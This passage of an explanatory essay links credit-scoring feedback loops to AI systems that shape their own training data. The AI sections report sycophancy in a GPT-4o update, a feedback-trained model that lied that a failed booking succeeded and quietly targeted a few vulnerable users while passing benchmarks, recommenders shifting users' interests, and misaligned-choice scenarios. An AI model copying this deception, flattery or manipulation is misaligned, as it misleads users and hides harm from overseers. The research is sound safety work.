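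Leaving out late payments protects these tenants, but depending on the lender's cutoff, it can hurt those who always pay on time, much as deleting public records hurt people who had none. Suppose 800 of 1,000 renters always pay on time and would default on 5 percent of loans, while the other 200 sometimes pay late and would default on 20 percent. A lender that can't tell them apart has to treat everyone as an 8 percent risk, the average for the whole group. If it accepts risks of up to 6 percent, it refuses all 1,000 instead of approving the 800. If it accepts risks of up to 10 percent, it approves everyone, so positive-only reporting helps the 200 late payers and the other 800 still get loans.

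### Lending in order to learn

A rent record shows whether Dana pays her rent, but to learn whether people like her would repay a loan, a lender has to lend to some of them. Durand and Chapman proposed this in the 1940s, and researchers now call it exploration. It produces real outcomes, so the lender has less need to estimate them statistically.

The simplest method is to approve a random sample of the applicants a lender would normally refuse. Suppose 10,000 applicants score below the lender's cutoff and it approves 2 percent of them. The lender then gives each of these 200 borrowers a weight of 50 when it trains its next model. This weighting is reliable because the lender chose the borrowers from that group purely by chance.

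Suppose each loan is for $500, 15 percent of the borrowers default, and the lender recovers nothing from them. The 30 defaults cost the lender $15,000. The other 170 borrowers pay $5,151 in interest, at the earlier rate of $30.30 per repaid loan, so the test has a net cost of $9,849, or about $49 per loan, before staff and funding costs.

The lender gets an estimated default rate with a 95 percent confidence interval of about

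0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.05.

The true rate for refused applicants is therefore probably between 10 and 20 percent.

| Test loans | Lost principal | Cost after interest | 95% interval for the default rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $3,750 | $2,462 | 5 to 25 |
| 200 | $15,000 | $9,849 | 10 to 20 |
| 800 | $60,000 | $39,396 | 12.5 to 17.5 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many loans. But 200 loans are enough to show that this lender, which breaks even at a default rate of 5.7 percent, would lose money by approving everyone below its cutoff. The loans also let the lender estimate the share of bad risks among refused applicants. In the British experiment, not knowing this share caused most of the strictest lender's loss of accuracy.

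The test is much less useful for finding good risks within the refused group. Suppose 50 of the 200 borrowers had no credit file and only two defaulted. The estimated default rate is 4 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so the lender still can't tell whether such loans would be profitable. Thirty defaults are also too few to train a model with dozens of features.

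### Testing where the lender knows least

A lender that uses a lottery spends most of the lottery's money on common types of applicant, including types it already understands. It can instead add a bonus to each applicant's estimated chance of repayment, with a larger bonus for less certain estimates. Suppose the lender requires a 90 percent chance of repayment and estimates 88 percent for two groups. The estimate for group A comes from 2,000 loans and has a standard error of 0.7 points, while the estimate for group B comes from 50 loans and has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the lender adds one standard error to each estimate, A reaches 88.7 percent and B reaches 92.6 percent, so it approves only B. If the estimate for B is still 88 percent after 500 loans, the bonus falls to 1.5 points, which brings B to 89.5 percent, and the lender stops approving the group.

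That rule approves everyone in group B at first. Thompson sampling, a more moderate version, draws a plausible repayment rate at random for each applicant and approves the applicant if that rate is above 90 percent. With the same figures, it would approve about a third of group B and 0.3 percent of group A.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, 2020) provides evidence from hiring that an uncertainty bonus can work. A company learns how an applicant performs in an interview only by interviewing them. The paper used applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company to compare an algorithm that chose the applicants most likely to be hired with one that added a bonus for uncertainty. Both chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's screeners had picked. The algorithm without the bonus selected far fewer Black and Hispanic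 applicants than the screeners did, while the one with the bonus selected more.

The researchers tested the algorithms on past applications rather than in live hiring, so they still had to estimate how applicants the company had never interviewed would have done. A job offer also doesn't prove that someone will do the job well. The comparison with lending is imperfect too, because an unsuccessful interview wastes a few hours, whereas a bad loan costs the lender money and leaves the borrower with a damaged credit record.

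Lenders may therefore want a limit on their losses. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, propose a method that caps the expected share of approved applicants who turn out badly:

1. Divide applicants into types the lender has seen often enough to predict and types it hasn't.
2. Train a model on the familiar types, with a limit on bad approvals that is stricter than the overall cap.
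3. Use the room this leaves under the cap to approve some of the unfamiliar types.
4. Add their outcomes to the data, move any type that now has enough of them into the familiar group, and repeat.

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 ordinary loans with a 5 percent default rate and sets the cap at 6 percent. If test borrowers default 15 percent of the time, it can make n test loans as long as

(50 + 0.15n) / (1,000 + n) ≤ 0.06,

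which allows 111. A lender whose ordinary loans already default at 6 percent could make none.

Other methods approve everyone in the first few rounds and become selective later. Keswani and colleagues object that no bank would accept such large early losses. They prove that their own method eventually explores every type of applicant and approaches the best model that respects the cap. In tests on two standard data sets, one about credit and one about income, it found more of the good risks in every group with only a small loss in overall performance. The proof assumes that new applicants keep coming from the same population, but a recession or a change in advertising could make that assumption false.

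The method can also include fairness rules, such as similar approval rates across groups. An American lender couldn't legally set different standards by race or sex to meet such a rule. It could instead make exploratory loans to people with thin files, which would reach some of the people the rule would help. Group differences in scores among people with fuller files would remain.

### Why one lender explores too little

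If a test reveals a group that defaults only 4 percent of the time, each $500 loan to that group earns an average of 0.96 × $30.30 − 0.04 × $500 = $9.09. The lender needs about 1,080 such loans to recover the $9,849 it spent. With 2,000 good customers in the group, the discovery is worth about $18,200.

But the lender may not keep those customers. Once test borrowers' payments appear in their credit files, rivals can make them offers, and developers can use their records to build the next bureau score. If four lenders share the 2,000 customers equally, the one that ran the test earns about $4,500 and loses money overall. The test would have been worthwhile for the four lenders together, but none has a reason to pay for it alone. Economists therefore describe credit histories as a public good, and Burke and colleagues cite work suggesting that companies will invest too little in them as a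 result.

A lender doesn't have to report to the bureaus, so it could protect its investment by keeping the results to itself. Its borrowers would then repay their loans without building a record that anyone else could see. Lenders could instead share the cost of a joint test, or a government could cover some of the losses. The problem doesn't stop every lender, since the British lender and Monedo both paid for their own tests. A large lender that expects to keep most of its customers has more reason to pay for a test than a small one.

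### Whether the test is fair to borrowers

At a 15 percent default rate, most of the borrowers accepted for exploration repay. The lender would otherwise refuse them only because the interest from 170 good loans doesn't cover the losses from 30 bad ones. The objection that exploration means lending to people whom the lender expects to default is much stronger if the lender accepts applicants who are more likely to default than repay.

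The lender and the borrower can break even at very different risks of default. With the invented figures used earlier for how loans change scores, a borrower's score rises on average as long as the risk of default is below 25 percent, while this lender makes money only below 5.7 percent. On average, loans between these two rates lose the lender money but help the borrower's record, so tests are easiest to justify in this range. The lender can't be sure in advance which applicants fall in this range, but it could start with a small batch and stop if too many default.

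Even with a positive average, 30 people still end up with a default, and their losses help produce information that benefits the lender and later applicants. In a medical trial, researchers would have to ask for their consent first. A lender could likewise tell applicants that the loan is part of a test, keep the amount small, and forgive the debt of those who can't pay without reporting the default. It would still see the outcomes it needs for its own model. But these protections may make the results less useful for predicting repayment on ordinary loans, because borrowers who know that a default has no consequences may repay less often, and how someone repays $100 may reveal little about how they would handle a car loan.

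## What the credit record implies for AI systems that shape their own training data

A language model or a news recommender can affect its later training data in more ways than a credit score can. It may lose the people it serves badly, much as a lender loses information about the people it refuses. It can also change what its remaining users want, and it can write text that ends up in the next model's training data. Researchers have some evidence for each effect, but much of it comes from simulations, and few studies follow a real system through the full feedback loop.

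### People who stop using a system

A developer can lose data about people without refusing anyone service. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which have worked less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers get frustrated and stop using the assistant, its developer receives fewer recordings of accents like theirs, and the next version may work even worse for them.

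The developer's statistics may improve in the meantime. Suppose 800 native and 200 non-native speakers use an assistant equally often, and it recognizes 95 percent of the first group's commands and 80 percent of the second's, or 92 percent overall. If 150 of the non-native speakers leave, the overall figure rises to 94.1 percent, although the assistant hasn't improved for anyone. A lender that tests its score only on approved loans can mislead itself in the same way. Pagan and colleagues cite research on the accent gap but describe the departures only as a possibility, so it is unclear how often such users leave.

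A system that works well could also reduce the data available to others. A programmer who asks a chatbot for help may no longer post the question on a public forum. The chatbot's owner might be able to train on the conversation, but its competitors can't, just as other lenders learn nothing from a loan that nobody reports to a credit bureau. The conversation may also be less useful than a forum thread, where other people can correct a wrong answer. The loss to later models would depend on whether people keep posting the questions that chatbots can't answer.

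### Training on users' approval

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In such training, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI believes that this change and several others together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

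Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the update and began withdrawing it on April 28. The user trial had measured ratings, preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same signal that training had rewarded and was poorly suited to revealing flaws in that signal.

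This case carries weight because it involved a real product with 500 million weekly users. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison that removed only the rating signal. The episode also covers only part of the loop. Users' existing taste for agreement may have changed the model, but a few days was too short to show whether the model changed users and, through that, their later ratings.

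In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of training over several rounds with simulated users.

1. A safety-trained open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talks to users played by another copy of a language model.
2. The simulated users' feedback identifies especially good and especially bad conversations.
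3. The researchers train the model to produce more responses like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones.
4. The updated model talks to users again, and the process repeats.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users gave poor ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted support for using drugs or committing violence.

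In a further test, only 2 percent of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from hints in their background descriptions and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. If a model gave harmful advice in 90 percent of conversations with that 2 percent of users and in none of the others, 98.2 percent of its conversations would still be harmless, so an average would barely reveal the problem. After this training, the model scored no differently from the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

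The obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing in safety data improved the benchmark scores but had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking.

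These results show what approval-based training can produce, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that determined the simulated ratings. They found similar behavior in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small and old by 2026 standards.

### Better predictions through different users

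A developer that rewards approval gives its model an obvious reason to influence people, but a model whose only goal is accurate prediction can have one too. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied such systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system's own behavior changes the data it receives. For example, a news recommender can change who visits the site or what visitors like to read. If this makes its visitors more predictable, the recommender's accuracy rises.

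Whether a system learns to exploit its influence on its own training data depends on how its developer trains it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a behavior would improve performance but the training method would not lead the system to learn it, even with unlimited training.

In their simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each if the model ignores its effect on later rounds. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. If both numbers start with a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its error to about 1.25 but cuts the first number's error to zero, for a total of about 1.25.

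Learners almost never picked up this trick under ordinary training, because each update reduces the error on the current round, where moving away from zero only makes the prediction worse. The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has drifted above 0.5 by chance gets easier data, so it scores among the best and gets copied. In large populations, learners often ended up using the trick, even though their prediction target hadn't changed.

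One fix, called context swapping, moves the learners between separate copies of the environment, so when a learner makes the next round easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner takes its place. This mostly removed the problem in the simple tests.

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on an article. They assumed that seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users who like the top article come back more often and others less often. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without.

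Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. A single type of user typically dominated the site after a few hundred steps. At the same accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did, but only above 60 percent. Context swapping didn't help here.

The simulation shows that the method used to choose between models can reward changing people, even if no individual model was designed to do so. It can't show how easily real news sites change their readers, because the researchers built the changes in users into it. A company that tries several recommenders on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the most accurate one could also reward changing users. A lender that kept whichever scoring model had the lowest error after two years could likewise favor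 one that made defaults easier to predict by charging risky borrowers more.

### Model output in later training data

Refusing a loan leaves a gap in the data, whereas a chatbot adds new text to the web. Training later models on that text can cause model collapse, a process that Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 and that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Rare events and unusual wording appear less often in generated text than in the text the model was trained on, so each generation of models loses a little more of them and the output becomes repetitive.

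Chance alone can produce part of this effect. Suppose 2 of 200 texts are in a rare dialect. A model learns these proportions and writes 200 new texts, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of the new texts is in the dialect is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If that happens, no later model can recover the dialect. When each new model repeats this process, the dialect disappears within ten generations in about 70 percent of cases. Similarly, a lender that stops lending to a group after an unlucky trial gets no new repayment data that could correct its decision.

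The usual response to model collapse is to keep the original data, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested in 2024. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when developers train models only on generated data, but that several studies have reduced it by keeping the old data when adding new data.

A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the first model estimates an average from a batch of real observations, and its estimate has an error variance of v. It then generates a batch of the same size for the next model, which does the same for the one after it. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a fresh error of v. If the developer keeps all the batches, the newest makes up only 1/k of the data at generation k, so it adds only v/k². The total is then

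v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...),

which never exceeds 1.65v.

| Generation | Error variance, replacing old data | Error variance, keeping old data | Real data as a share of what is kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00v | 1.00v | 100 |
| 2 | 2.00v | 1.25v | 50 |
| 5 | 5.00v | 1.46v | 20 |
| 10 | 10.00v | 1.55v | 10 |
| 100 | 100.00v | 1.63v | 1 |

This calculation covers only random error. If every model also overstated the average by one unit, the overstatement after 100 generations would reach 99 units if the developer replaced the old data each time and 4.2 units if the developer kept it. Keeping the data therefore slows the growth of a systematic error but doesn't stop it. The share of real data also keeps falling. In a *ForTIFAI* (2025) experiment modeled on Gerstgrasser and colleagues' work, it drops from 100 to 15 percent over six stages.

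Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a review that found eight definitions. The third column of the table shows collapse under the strictest definition, which counts any increase in error compared with training on real data alone, but not under one that requires a rapid and critical decline.

*Position* (2026), a paper on model collapse and low-resource communities, argues that small languages are more vulnerable because generated text can more easily overwhelm a small stock of real text. It adds that dialects and minority viewpoints are often already rare in the training data. Keeping the original data would preserve the two dialect texts in the example, but someone would have to collect a third, which the paper describes as expensive and often unpaid work. The paper relies on earlier studies of how collapse works, so it is better evidence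 that these communities are at risk than of how much they have already lost.

*Agentic Large Language Models* cites research in which relying on a few sources of generated text made a model more fragile than relying on many. Lending has a similar weakness when every lender uses the same score.

### Beliefs that come back as evidence

Text can also return to a model through its users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) considers people who tell a model what they believe and then treat its answer as independent evidence, even though the model learned that answer partly from them.

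Suppose 100 people use one model, and each has one unit of evidence about some quantity. The model gives each person's view a weight of 0.2, and each person gives the model's view a weight of 0.2. After one round trip, the original evidence comes back to each person as 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 extra units, though nobody has learned anything new. In general, with N − 1 people and one model, the echo grows if

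(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is the model's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the model. Early mistakes then grow faster than new observations can correct them, and the group becomes confident in a false answer. If both weights were 0.05, the result would be 0.25, so the echo would fade and the group would eventually reach the truth.

In this model of belief, people never talk to each other and don't account for the AI having learned from them, and the AI's only source of information is its users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and independent sources could prevent lock-in, and that people may trust each opinion less when it comes from a larger group.

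Another simulation used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to represent 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that, unknown to them, took its views from the group. In one run, about the legacy of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, beliefs started out divided and were almost identical after 200 rounds. The evidence from real users is less clear. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the variety of concepts in people's messages dropped after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, but in other cases it rose. A new version may also attract different users or tasks, so the drops are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish it.

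AI systems might also learn how to behave from what people write about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters and giving each one scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model could make its successor loyal to its own goals instead of the developer's. For some scenarios but not others, the researchers had added thousands of generated texts about similar situations to the training data.

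| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with related texts (%) | Misaligned choices, other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misbehaving AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The added stories made up about 1 percent of the training data. Stories of good behavior had a large effect that carried over to the other questions, but the effect of stories of misbehavior was small and limited to the original questions. All four models then had the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good stories still chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with the bad stories also did better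 than the ordinary one, though Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such stories caused lasting harm.

The study supports adding good examples more strongly than it supports the worry that reports of AI misbehavior will make the next model worse. It also tests only one step of that loop, and a model's choice between two written options may not predict what it would do with real tools.

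### Where lending is a poor guide

Repayment is a fairly clear outcome. Lenders can argue about whether 90 days late is the right threshold for default, but they can usually tell whether the money arrived. A thumbs-up is a much less reliable sign that a chatbot's advice was good. A lender's main problem is that it sees no outcome for the people it refuses, whereas a chatbot's developer may have ratings from every kind of user and still not know whether its model helped them.

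Some of the missing data is also easier to replace than missing loan outcomes. Nobody can look up how a person would have repaid a loan she never received, but a developer can pay non-native speakers who don't use voice assistants to record speech that can be transcribed correctly. Developers can also use text written before chatbots were common, though it won't contain recent events and can't undo changes in what people want or believe.

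Data generated by a model can also contain information from outside the model, as when the model writes a computer program and a reliable test shows that it works. Lenders have no such test for a guess about whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Practices for developers

Credit bureaus record that a lender looked at an applicant's file but not whether the lender refused the applicant. AI developers could avoid this mistake by logging every request their system declines and every type of text their filters discard, along with the model version and the reason. The log should include staff decisions to override the system, since lenders' unrecorded reasons for approving people can bias the next model. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical example in which patients with asthma seemed less likely to die of pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A model trained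 without the treatment records could lead doctors to give patients with asthma less care.

Developers also need to compare users with people the system has not affected. The Federal Reserve Board struggled to measure the effect of credit scoring partly because most large lenders were already using it by the end of the 1970s. A news site could randomly give 1,000 users a chronological list instead of recommendations. Suppose that after a year 30 percent of them mostly read politics, compared with 40 percent of other users. The margin of error on the first figure is about 3 points, so the recommender probably caused most of the difference. This comparison would miss effects that reach both groups, such as newspapers writing more about politics because the recommender promotes it.

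For text, the equivalent is an archive known to predate the system's release, with later material labeled by source where possible. Developers can train on the archive and use it to check whether new models have lost rare words, dialects or opinions.

Developers should test models on outcomes that neither the model nor its training signal selected. In the British lending experiment, testing only on approved applicants made the strictest lender's model look far more accurate than it was. The developer of a voice assistant could test it on a sample of the whole population, including people who have never used it. The developer of a booking assistant could check whether the ticket exists instead of asking whether the customer was pleased. Developers should also report results for small groups separately, because harm to 2 percent of users can disappear in an average.

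Exploration often costs AI developers less than it costs lenders, who have to absorb defaults. A recommender could fill one slot in 100 with a randomly chosen article and record the probability of choosing it. Clicks on those articles would show what readers like beyond what the model already predicts. Random selection is a bad way to learn about dangerous advice, because mistakes can harm the user. Companies may spend too little on data that also helps their rivals, such as public recordings of rare accents, for the same reason that a single lender has little incentive to pay for test loans.

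Finally, developers should track which users leave. The assistant in the earlier example seemed to improve from 92 to 94.1 percent only because its remaining users were easier to understand. Weighting the results by the original mix of users would have kept the figure at 92 percent. The developer could also contact a random sample of former users, because usage records may not show why they left.

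The evidence for these practices comes mostly from lending and simulations. Companies would need to test them on deployed AI systems to learn which are worth their cost.

### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The Act treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

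The rule may not cover the usual way of building a credit score. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret it as applying to online learning, in which a model continuously updates itself with new data. A developer that fits a new score from scratch every few years could fall outside it, even though past lending decisions still shape the data. Nolte and colleagues argue that such developers may still have to address feedback loops under Article 15(1), which requires appropriate accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life. But the Act doesn't define "consistent" or explain how to measure consistency.

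Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems, so a general chatbot or news recommender isn't covered merely because its output returns as training data. Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general duties into specific requirements, but work on them has run late.

That delay was one reason for the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, including those for credit, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027. Most systems in use before then must comply only if their designs later change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. If a private lender introduces a score in November 2027, whether the score ever has to comply may therefore depend on whether regulators consider retraining it a significant design change.
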